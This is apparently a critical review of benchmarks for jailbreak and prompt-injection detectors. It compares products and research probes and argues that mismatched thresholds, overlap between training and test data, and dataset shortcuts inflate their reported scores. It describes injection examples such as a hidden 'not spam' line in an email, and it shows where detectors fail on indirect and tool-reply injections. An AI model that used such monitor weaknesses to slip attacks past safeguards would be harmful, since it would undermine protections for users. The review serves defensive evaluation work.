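| SusFactor, undated (2025 or later) | AUROC of 0.954 on JailbreakBench and 0.878 on WildGuardTest | Outside researchers' benchmarks, adapted by 0DIN | Five systems on the first, six on the second | 0.5 for every system |
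| SALLIE, April 2026 | F1 of 0.87 across text and images | About 2,550 inputs that SALLIE's authors took from public benchmarks | Six detectors and two prompted judges | Tuned for SALLIE and most rivals, default for JailGuard |
| Gate, May 2026 | F1 of 97.4% | 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks | Rivals' published scores | One for all datasets, with an FPR of about 1% |
| NeuralTrust's indirect-injection detector, July 2026 | AUROC of 0.9997 | Part of NeuralTrust's own training corpus | Nothing | Not needed for AUROC |

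Newer papers still use the JailGuard and GenTel-Shield results, although these are now mainly of historical interest. Azov and colleagues use JailGuard as a baseline, and Goehausen and Sousa take some of their scores for Lakera Guard from the GenTel-Safe paper. For JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 or on MiniGPT-4, an early model that reads images, though their paper did not appear in a journal until December 2025.

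### Rivals built for another job

Many of the methods JailGuard is compared against are not detectors. SmoothLLM, for example, scrambles a few characters in several copies of a prompt to try to break the attack and make the model refuse. Self-reminder adds an instruction telling the model to avoid harmful content. Neither labels the input as an attack, so Zhang and colleagues searched the model's replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted each reply containing one as a detection.

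Checking whether the reply contains a refusal is a reasonable way to score defences against jailbreaks, where a successful defence usually produces one, but it makes little sense for injections. If a spam email contains a hidden line telling a spam filter to answer "not spam", a good defence makes the model ignore the line and answer "spam". That reply contains no refusal, so it would count as a missed attack. Half of JailGuard's text attacks were injections, and two of the defences it was compared with were designed to make models ignore injected instructions. Their detection rates of 31% and 38% therefore probably understate how well they worked.

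A program that never raised an alarm would score 60% accuracy on the text data, which contains 4,000 attacks and 6,000 benign prompts. The best competing method, a version of SmoothLLM, scored 74.3%. It caught 45% of the attacks, and its precision implies an FPR of 6.1%. JailGuard caught 86% with an FPR of 13.8%. Part of its lead may therefore come from raising alarms more often, but probably not all of it, since a simpler version of JailGuard that only inserts punctuation caught 66% with an FPR of 8.1%.

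The dataset is also less varied than its 15 attack types suggest. Zhang and colleagues generated 300 prompts with one method, DeepInception, but only two of those prompts worked well enough to be included.

Three of the detectors that Azov and colleagues compared with SALLIE can read only text. In the image tests, these detectors received the accompanying text but not the image that carried the attack. The paper says that these tests do not compare fully multimodal detectors with each other. One of the three, EEG-Defender, still scored an F1 of 0.81 on image inputs, but it wrongly flagged 53% of the benign ones.

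A prompted judge is a more useful baseline because any buyer could set one up. Azov and colleagues tested two. Their abstract compares SALLIE's best F1 on images, 0.99, with 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.85 on images and beat the fully tuned SALLIE overall, 0.93 to 0.87. They report this plainly and argue that SALLIE avoids the cost and delay of having a second model write a verdict. That is a good reason for a company to use SALLIE on a model it hosts itself, but it is not a claim that SALLIE detects attacks best.

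### Tuned detectors against untuned ones

Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their data to choose JailGuard's threshold and its mix of alterations, then calculated its headline accuracy on the whole dataset, including that 70%. They compared it with a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They set the filter's threshold from a separate list of harmful requests instead, and it flagged 94% of the benign prompts. Anyone deploying the filter would have changed that threshold, so beating it at that setting means little.

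Azov and colleagues later put JailGuard at a similar disadvantage by running it at its original thresholds, although Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning it for each model. It missed 80% of the text injections and wrongly flagged 8% of the benign text. Because the thresholds were not adjusted for the new data, it is hard to tell how much of this failure comes from the method itself.

Azov and colleagues tuned the other threshold-based detectors, all by the same rule. On a separate validation set, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while keeping the false positive rate at or below 0.1%. This is much fairer than using default thresholds, but the detectors still ended up at very different operating points on the test data.

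| Detector | FPR on benign test text | Text injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| SALLIE (using Phi-3.5) | 0.5% | 32% |
| HiddenDetect | 2% | 70% |
| RCS-KCD (using Phi-3.5) | 32% | 0% |
| EEG-Defender | 77% | 62% |
| PIShield | 100% | 0% |

RCS-KCD, the method most similar to SALLIE, also compares a model's activations with stored examples. On Phi-3.5 it has a higher overall F1 than SALLIE, 0.91 against 0.87, but it flags nearly a third of the benign text. SALLIE flags almost no benign text but misses about a third of the injections. These results cannot show which method separates attacks from benign text better, because the two detectors strike different balances between false alarms and missed attacks.

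PIShield's result raises a further problem because Azov and colleagues ran the competing detectors themselves. PIShield flagged all of the benign text, even though that text came from its own researchers' dataset. A badly placed threshold or a faulty reproduction seems a more likely explanation than PIShield really failing on all of its own benign examples. One safeguard would be to reproduce a competing detector's published score on its original test before running it on a new one, and to publish the new comparison only if the reproduced score matches.

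Running every detector at the same threshold doesn't make their results comparable, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things in different detectors. 0DIN ran every system at 0.5 on 338 successful JailbreakBench attacks and 100 benign prompts. SusFactor missed fewer attacks than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (12.1% against 23.7%) but flagged more benign prompts (9% against 4%), so we can't tell from these figures which is better.

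The two have almost the same AUROC, at 0.954 and 0.946. 0DIN notes that the confidence intervals overlap and does not claim a significant win. The table gives no AUROC for two larger models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which missed fewer attacks than SusFactor but flagged 45% and 23% of the benign prompts, respectively. SusFactor therefore ranks first only among the systems that have an AUROC.

### How matching the FPR can reverse a ranking

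Suppose that researchers compare a new detector with an old one on 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts. The scores below are invented.

| Score | Old: attacks | Old: benign | New: attacks | New: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the new detector catches 80 attacks and the old one catches 60. Their F1 scores are 0.86 and 0.75. A paper could report a gain of 20 percentage points in recall over the previous best.

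But the new detector flagged five benign prompts, while the old one flagged only one. If the researchers lower the old detector's threshold to 0.3, it also flags five benign prompts and catches 90 attacks. If they instead raise the new detector's threshold to 0.8, both flag one benign prompt, and the old detector catches 60 attacks while the new one catches 40. The old detector is better at both false positive rates, and it looked worse only because its default threshold was stricter.

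The best detector at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% may not be the best at 5%, so researchers should compare detectors at the same FPR, set at a level that would be acceptable in a product. They also need each detector's scores, which a product that outputs only yes or no does not provide.

Li and colleagues don't report thresholds or FPRs for GenTel-Bench, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures are enough to calculate the FPRs. On the jailbreak portion, the rates are about 2% for GenTel-Shield, 6% for a rival called Hyperion and 7% for Lakera Guard. GenTel-Shield also caught more attacks than either, so it did better on both measures. The comparison with Protect AI's detector is less clear, because that detector caught only 79.8% of the jailbreaks to GenTel-Shield's 97.3% but had an FPR of only about 0.3%. A looser threshold might have closed some of the gap, but the published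 figures are not enough to tell how much.

NeuralTrust says it compares its jailbreak detector with Amazon's and Microsoft's products at "matched false-positive rates", but the rates are not equal. Its own detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 2.3%, while Amazon's caught 74.1% and Microsoft's 33.0%, both with an FPR that rounds to zero. On the test's 10,800 benign prompts, NeuralTrust's detector raised about 250 false alarms and each rival at most five. The rivals return only a category or a yes-or-no answer, so NeuralTrust could not freely adjust them to flag more prompts, but it could have raised its own threshold until its false alarms were as rare as theirs. The company warns that it designed the benchmark around its own attack categories, which gives it an advantage.

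### Test data that favours the winner

GenTel-Shield had a similar advantage. Li and colleagues kept its training data separate from GenTel-Bench, but they used their own list of risks both to guide the collection of training data and to organise the benchmark. This puts rivals trained with a different idea of an attack at a disadvantage. LangKit, which compares prompts with known attacks, still did better than GenTel-Shield at detecting attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, with an F1 of 99.3% against 97.9%. But LangKit caught only 38% of the attempts to hijack a model's task, so the ranking depended heavily on the type of attack.

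A less prominent test in the same paper is better evidence for GenTel-Shield than its GenTel-Bench results, because the data came from elsewhere. Li and colleagues combined 1,405 jailbreaks from one collection with 9,500 ordinary instructions from another. The accuracy figures add up only if the table's precision and recall columns were swapped. With the columns corrected, GenTel-Shield caught 99.6% of the jailbreaks with an FPR of about 3%, and Protect AI's detector caught 85.8% with an FPR of about 2%. However, GenTel-Shield's training data included jailbreaks from Reddit and a jailbreak-sharing site, so it may have been trained on similar prompts.

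The top-scoring detector has the greatest advantage when the test examples are a held-out part of its own training corpus. NeuralTrust tested its indirect-injection detector this way, and says so. The same test would be harder for a detector that wasn't trained on data from those sources.

The breakdown by source shows how this can inflate an average. Two of the seven sources supplied 94% of the attacks, and the detector caught all of those, but it caught only 81% of the 53 attacks hidden in web pages for browser agents. The overall detection rate is 99.8%, but it would be 96.5% if each source counted equally. NeuralTrust deserves credit for publishing the breakdown, but both averages are little evidence of how the detector would do on text from other sources.

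SALLIE's text results have a milder version of this problem because it was trained and tested on different examples from the same dataset, PIShield's. The image injections used to test it came from benchmarks not used in training. On one of these benchmarks, SALLIE missed all 140 injections with Google's Gemma 3 as the underlying model and none with Phi-3.5.

SusFactor's training data overlapped with the benchmark in another way. Its 68,935 training examples included 3,426 non-public attacks from 0DIN's bug bounty programme. 0DIN says it checked every training text against the benchmarks to rule out contamination. When it trained a second version without these attacks, the AUROC on JailbreakBench fell from 0.954 to 0.733, and the share of missed attacks rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. Some of that rise came from a change in operating point, which also lowered the FPR from 9% to 1%.

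0DIN presents this as evidence that its data is valuable, and the fall in AUROC supports that. But the loss was greatest on attacks that append strange strings of characters to a request. The private data includes such attacks, and they make up much of the JailbreakBench test, so the experiment may mainly show that training on this kind of attack helps a detector recognise it. The private data mattered less on WildGuardTest, where AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.800. SusFactor ranked third on that test, behind a Mistral moderation service and WildGuard, whose developers built the test.

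### The Gate AI evaluation

Goehausen and Sousa try to fix two of these faults: undisclosed operating points and thresholds tuned separately for each dataset. They are testing their own company's product, but they document their method in more detail than most vendors do.

They split the 12,111 samples into five parts and scored each part with a version of Gate trained on the other four. They then chose a single threshold that maximised F1 while keeping the overall FPR at about 1%, and used it for all 16 benchmarks. At this threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks. Its F1 was 97.4%, but flagging every sample would have scored 84%, because 73% of the samples were attacks.

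The single threshold is an improvement because a customer cannot change the setting to suit the benchmark that an incoming prompt resembles. It also revealed some weak results, including F1 scores of 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ILION-Bench, which contains role-playing prompts.

Goehausen and Sousa compared Gate with rivals' published scores, changing Gate's threshold to match each rival's published FPR. Their abstract states that they did this for every external comparison. But except for Lakera Guard, which has its own column, the results table shows a matched result only if re-tuning improved Gate's score, and three datasets have one.

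| Dataset | Gate's F1 at the single threshold | Best rival's F1 | Gate's F1 after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 90.8% | 88.0% (Sentinel v2) | 91.7%, at an FPR of 1.2% |
| BIPIA | 80.2% | 88.0% (JavelinGuard) | 91.9%, at an FPR of 0.0% |
| ILION-Bench | 74.6% | 85.2% (ILION) | 83.6%, at an FPR of 7.9% |

On BIPIA, re-tuning the threshold turned a loss of nearly eight points into a win of nearly four. Goehausen and Sousa chose the new threshold using the same 125 samples they used to score Gate, and they acknowledge that this slightly overstates the result. With so few samples, the overstatement could be larger. On deepset, they compare Gate with Vigil, which has an F1 of 61.5%, instead of the stronger Sentinel v2, so Gate's lead looks like 30 points instead of three.

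Lakera Guard appears on seven datasets, but only two comparisons match a published FPR. Two other datasets contain only benign prompts, so the FPR is the result being compared. The remaining three come from GenTel-Bench, where Goehausen and Sousa describe Lakera Guard's operating point as unknown and set Gate's FPR to 1%. Li and colleagues' figures imply that Lakera Guard's FPR was about 7%, so this choice put Gate at a disadvantage, yet Gate still scored higher. But those Lakera Guard scores date from 2024, and the product may well have changed by the time Gate was tested.

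Gate's bigger advantage is that it trained on other samples from all 16 benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa label rivals' self-reported scores as upper bounds because those rivals may have trained on the same datasets. The same caution applies to Gate's scores. Its first places on eight datasets show that a detector trained on samples from these benchmarks can do very well on more samples from them, but not that Gate would beat the same rivals on a customer's traffic. The company also trains the version it sells on additional internal data, so that version differs somewhat from the detector in the paper.

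### Comparisons with no new detector to promote

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences on a wide range of public datasets and found that simple baselines can compete with many state-of-the-art defences on unfamiliar data. The 2024 abstract reports the same main finding but gives the number of defences as 18. The researchers work at IBM and included one of its products, Granite Guardian, so they had some stake in the results, but their main finding does not favour that product.

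The paper trained several simple classifiers on one group of datasets and tested them on another group, which contained 376 attacks and 10,327 benign prompts. The smallest was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its only input was which words a prompt contained. The others were fine-tuned versions of older language models, including GPT-2 and DeBERTa. The false positive rates (FPRs) below are calculated from the paper's precision figures.

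| Detector | Attacks caught | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39.6% | 0.02% | 0.951 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 75.5% | 1.2% | 0.969 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 91.0% | 2.9% | 0.976 |
| LangKit injection detector | 65.4% | 1.6% | 0.954 |
| Protect AI | 55.1% | 1.5% | 0.772 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 2.2% | Not given |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 5.2% | Not given |

The GPT-2 classifier caught more attacks than LangKit, Protect AI and Llama Guard 2, with fewer false alarms than any of them, so its advantage over them does not depend on a favourable threshold. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that the random forest generalises poorly, but its poor result may be partly due to a strict threshold. The random forest flagged only about two of the 10,327 benign prompts, and its AUROC was almost as high as LangKit's. With a looser threshold, it would probably have caught many more attacks.

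The test data was certain to be new only to the classifiers that the IBM team trained, since the developers of the other detectors may have used it. Even for the IBM classifiers, the attacks may have been familiar in style, because the training and test data both included jailbreaks collected online. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either the public datasets represent real attacks well enough, in which case classifiers that need little compute are a good choice, or more complex detectors do generalise better and the datasets are too narrow to show it. Public collections reuse old templates heavily, which makes the second explanation plausible. Either way, a paper that claims progress should compare its new detector with a small classifier trained on the same data, because a detector that can't beat that classifier gains little from its design.

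Wang and colleagues measured the delay and graphics memory that defences add, as well as ASR and FPR. They tested 13 set-ups of existing defences against nine types of attack. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against Llama 3. The lowest average was 13.5%, for a version of GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons about a prompt before judging it. With SmoothLLM, JailGuard's best rival, the average was 30.3%, higher than with no defence.

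The version of GuardReasoner that checks prompts used the most memory and was among the slowest detectors. Wang and colleagues combined five equally weighted measures into one score: ASR, FPR, delay, memory and the share of attacks that pass the detector. Prompt Guard came first and the prompt-checking GuardReasoner last. The perplexity filter let 96% of attacks through but still ranked above GuardReasoner because it was faster, used less memory and rarely flagged benign prompts.

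The ranking depends on those weights. Without delay and memory, the version of GuardReasoner that checks replies moves from eleventh place to first, and Prompt Guard drops from first to seventh. A bank with spare computing power and a start-up that runs a free chatbot could reasonably choose different detectors from the same results. Wang and colleagues make this possible by publishing the separate measures, and they say that the best choice depends on the deployment. However, they do not set the detectors to a common FPR, so some of the differences in protection may come from thresholds.

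Newer comparisons include Fomin's and Shire and Kim's from 2026. Fomin's uneven results for Protect AI's detector show why a fixed set of rival detectors is not enough, because the same detector could be a strong or weak baseline depending on which attacks a new paper tests.

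## Do high scores carry over to attacks from a new source?

Suppose a developer trains a detector on two datasets, one of 1,000 attacks typed into a chatbot and the other of 1,000 harmless business emails. The detector learns only to pass anything with a subject line and flag everything else. It classifies all 2,000 texts correctly, and would do just as well on more texts from the same two sources. The developer then tests it on a third dataset, which has 500 emails containing planted instructions and 500 ordinary questions to a chatbot. The detector passes all the emails and flags all the questions, so it misclassifies all 1,000 texts.

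### Cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out

The usual way of testing a classifier would not reveal this fault. In five-fold cross-validation, as in the Gate evaluation, researchers shuffle the examples into five equal parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Every part contains chat attacks and business emails from the same two datasets, so the subject-line rule works in all five rounds. A separate test set drawn from the same datasets has the same weakness.

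Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) splits the examples by source instead:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Score that classifier on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the remaining datasets.

For datasets D₁ to Dₖ, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. In the example above, the round that sets aside the third dataset would expose the subject-line rule.

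Researchers in other areas of machine learning have long used this kind of test. Fomin brought it to attack detection, where many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. AUROC needs both, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds and calculated a single AUROC. However, the pooled scores come from many different classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.3 from another. Part of a fall in pooled AUROC can therefore come from mismatched scales. This affects cross-validation less because its five classifiers train on nearly the same mixture of data.

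### How far the scores fall

Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The classifiers were simple probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin merged the two password-game datasets, which left 17 rounds of leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing for each of four language models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
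|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two figures for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points, a discrepancy too large to be explained by rounding. Fomin's earlier abstract gives only the 8.4-point gap, and the current version of the paper adds the other models.

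The four probes have similar, nearly perfect scores in cross-validation, but those scores don't show how well the probes handle attacks from a new source. With Llama, the chance that a random benign prompt outscores a random attack rises 22-fold, from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% on the new source.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. Six have an official test set, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the rest of the same dataset with one trained on none of it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

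| Dataset | Accuracy when trained on the same source | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half attacks, half benign) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. The probe does badly on deepset in both columns, so the small gap there is not evidence that its performance carries over well. Deepset's official test also has only 116 prompts. SafeGuard is the only dataset here on which the probe does well without having trained on it, perhaps because other datasets in the training mix resemble it.

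Results vary just as much within one type of attack. Under LODO, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. A larger model does not ensure a high detection rate. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 28.7% of the InjecAgent attacks at one layer and 64.8% at another. The choice of layer also matters for Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% at the final layer and 7.4% at layer 19. Layer 19 slightly beats the final layer on AdvBench, so choosing a layer by its AdvBench results would not reveal this weakness.

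These accuracy figures all use a threshold of 0.5, and a better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav, so any single setting would do badly on at least one dataset. But a user facing a new kind of attack would not know which threshold to choose, and in some cases no threshold would help. The AUROC on BIPIA alone, which depends on neither the threshold nor the pooling of scores, was 0.655.

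The gap remains without the datasets made up entirely of attacks or entirely of benign prompts, such as the two in the opening example. Fomin excluded these and BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, and accuracy on the remaining five datasets still fell by 12.5 points.

### Do classifiers learn to recognise the dataset?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with attacks, like the subject line in the opening example. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Many of the datasets contain only one class, so a classifier that recognizes the source can often predict the label without detecting an attack.

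To find out whether the attack probes rely on such features, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The version for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on a typical token. The probe gives each feature a weight, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives the removal of a dataset:

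rⱼ = minimum over i of (wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight when dataset i is left out. The result is called the feature's retention. For example, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 0.2 when Mosscap is left out, and about 1.9 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is then 0.2 / 2.0, or 0.1. A negative value means that the feature switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, or the reverse.

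Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) with Gemma-3-27B. With Llama, the share falls to 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the two would not have found them.

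A feature can have low retention and still detect real attacks. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that recognised attempts to extract a password would lose most of its weight when Mosscap was removed, and would count as a shortcut. This may have affected the count, since Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset.

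The direct test of the shortcut explanation also gave it little support. If the 14 features caused the gap, deleting them from the Llama probe should have improved its results on unseen datasets. When Fomin deleted them, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and take their place, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

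Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the source dataset, removed them, and retrained the probes. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

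In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut explanation by changing the prompts instead of the probe. They trained each probe on one benign and one harmful dataset, much as in the opening example. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, two datasets not used in training. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the held-out prompts, so high scores there did not require understanding harm.

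They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes flagged 17% or less. This is strong evidence that the probes were reacting to phrasing. It would be stronger if the probes had also been shown to miss harmful requests reworded in the same way.

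The underlying models probably contained the information needed for a better decision. When the researchers asked three of them whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset correctly. However, these were plain harmful requests from well-known collections, which are easier to recognise than a disguised jailbreak or an instruction hidden in an email.

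### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. One was removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions. Adversarial training, which penalises the classifier if a second network can tell the datasets apart, raised accuracy under LODO by 0.4 points on average, but results varied widely between datasets. Giving smaller datasets more weight lowered accuracy by 1.0 or 0.5 points, depending on how strongly the weights favoured them. Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points, and balancing attacks against benign prompts made no difference. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma produced the largest gain, 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist, but all the gains were much smaller than the gap.

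In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of that instruction, and the system then discarded the instruction so that it did not affect the model's actual reply.

They tested this under LODO on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. Because some datasets contain only one class, they compared each dataset's attacks with the same pool of benign prompts. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 with Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already about 94%. The largest gains came on the datasets where the probe had been weakest. With Llama, AUROC rose from 80.0% to 90.9% on deepset and from 80.9% to 91.1% on HarmBench.

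The names of the two classes hardly affected AUROC. Telling Llama to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6 points, while adding a sentence about the ocean didn't raise it at all. The names did matter at a strict threshold of 1% FPR, where the Llama probe caught 19.6 points more of the attacks with the real names than with no instruction, and 8.4 points fewer with the letters.

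David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap. They say that their prompts are chat-style and that the benefit for tool calls or heavily formatted text is a conjecture. Their 13 datasets leave out BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail-Inject, the three collections of indirect injections in the earlier study. This is a serious omission for anyone hoping to use the method in an agent that reads email, which needs protection against indirect injections.

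### Ready-made detectors and judges on the same data

Fomin also ran several existing detectors on the collection. As described earlier, of ProtectAI's and deepset's detectors, one missed most indirect injections and the other flagged most benign prompts. To compare the probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a prompted judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match each detector's FPR. The probe had never trained on the dataset being tested. Each pair of columns in the table shows the share of attacks caught by one of these detectors and by the probe at the same FPR.

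| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, FPR 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, FPR 3.0% | Judge | Probe, FPR 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in tool replies | Not tested | 24.3% | Not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
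| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, the probe outperforms all three other detectors on indirect attacks and attacks on agents at matched FPRs. The table supports this for Llama Guard 3 and the judge, but not for Prompt Guard 2, which detected nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe. At an FPR of 0.4%, the probe is clearly weaker than Prompt Guard 2 on three of the four attack types on which both were tested. Neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Llama Guard 3 could be tested on tool replies, for the reason given earlier.

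The perfect score for password extraction may be misleading. Every prompt in that row follows the same system prompt about protecting a password, and Prompt Guard 2 may have been reacting to that text rather than to anything the player wrote. Running it on harmless messages after the same system prompt would show whether it was.

The comparison also disadvantages the probe, because developers may have trained the other detectors on some of these public collections.

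The judge's results depended heavily on its instructions. Fomin tested four sets of instructions, including the security-analyst one described earlier, on about 10,000 indirect injections and benign prompts.

| Instruction to the judge | TPR on indirect injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the input is safe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The same, with indirect injection named as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
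| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The underlying model was the same throughout, but naming the threat more than doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so the plain instruction was a worse baseline. A paper that compared its detector only with the plain version could report beating "an LLM judge" by a wide margin, and another could make the judge look excellent by reporting the last row's TPR without its FPR. On these prompts the probe caught 68.2% of the injections with an FPR of 3.4%, more than the judge with worked examples caught at almost the same FPR. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do as a judge.

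### Different tests, different winners

LODO gives one result for each dataset, but many papers pick just one or two outside datasets and call the result a test of generalisation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows how much can depend on that choice. The study trained several detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, then tested them on 149 other prompts from the same sources and on three outside sets:

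- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 384 ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca
- 339 injections from a collection called r1char9, with the 339 harmless sentences from NotInject
- 3,986 prompts from Qualifire, half of them attacks

The table shows the AUROC of four detectors, averaged over three random selections of training data. The word-frequency model only counts words and pairs of words. The embedding model uses a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers fine-tuned.

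| Detector | Same sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | r1char9 and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.896 | 0.673 | 0.923 | 0.743 |
| Embedding | 0.933 | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.803 |
| RoBERTa | 0.982 | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| DeBERTa | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.815 |

The word-frequency model was the worst of the four on three of the tests but the best on the one that takes its harmless sentences from NotInject, where it scored even higher than on its own sources. That test was meant to be hard, because the NotInject sentences contain words such as "ignore". The study attributes the result to wording that happens to separate the attacks from the benign sentences. One likely reason is that all the attacks come from one dataset and all the benign sentences from another, as in the opening example, so an outside test can contain shortcuts too. The test with HarmBench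 and Alpaca has the same design. Only Qualifire has both kinds of prompt in a single collection.

Adding indicators for phrases typical of attacks to the word-frequency model lowered its AUROC on the NotInject test from 0.923 to 0.778 but raised it on the HarmBench test from 0.673 to 0.739. A developer who ran only one of these tests would therefore decide whether to include the indicators based on which test it was.

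The best model also depended on the measure. On Qualifire, RoBERTa had a higher AUROC than the embedding model. But the embedding model with some added rules had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts), at 0.730 against RoBERTa's 0.643. At an FPR of 1%, RoBERTa caught 55% of attacks from familiar sources, 44% in the HarmBench test and 10% in Qualifire.

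LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that uses ProtectAI's detector, was also inconsistent. Its macro-F1 was 0.724 on Qualifire, close to the best result, but 0.454 on the NotInject test. This suggests that the small training set is not the only cause of inconsistent results, although 694 prompts is very few by current standards and probably made the trained detectors more erratic. DeBERTa's AUROC on the NotInject test had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the three selections of training data, which is larger than the differences between its score and those of RoBERTa and the word-frequency model.

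*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found the same kind of reversal among 15 released detectors. To get realistic tool outputs for the detectors to read, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. These outputs were certain to be benign. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The results below are the shares of attacks caught at an FPR of 1%, with the threshold set separately for each benchmark.

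| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
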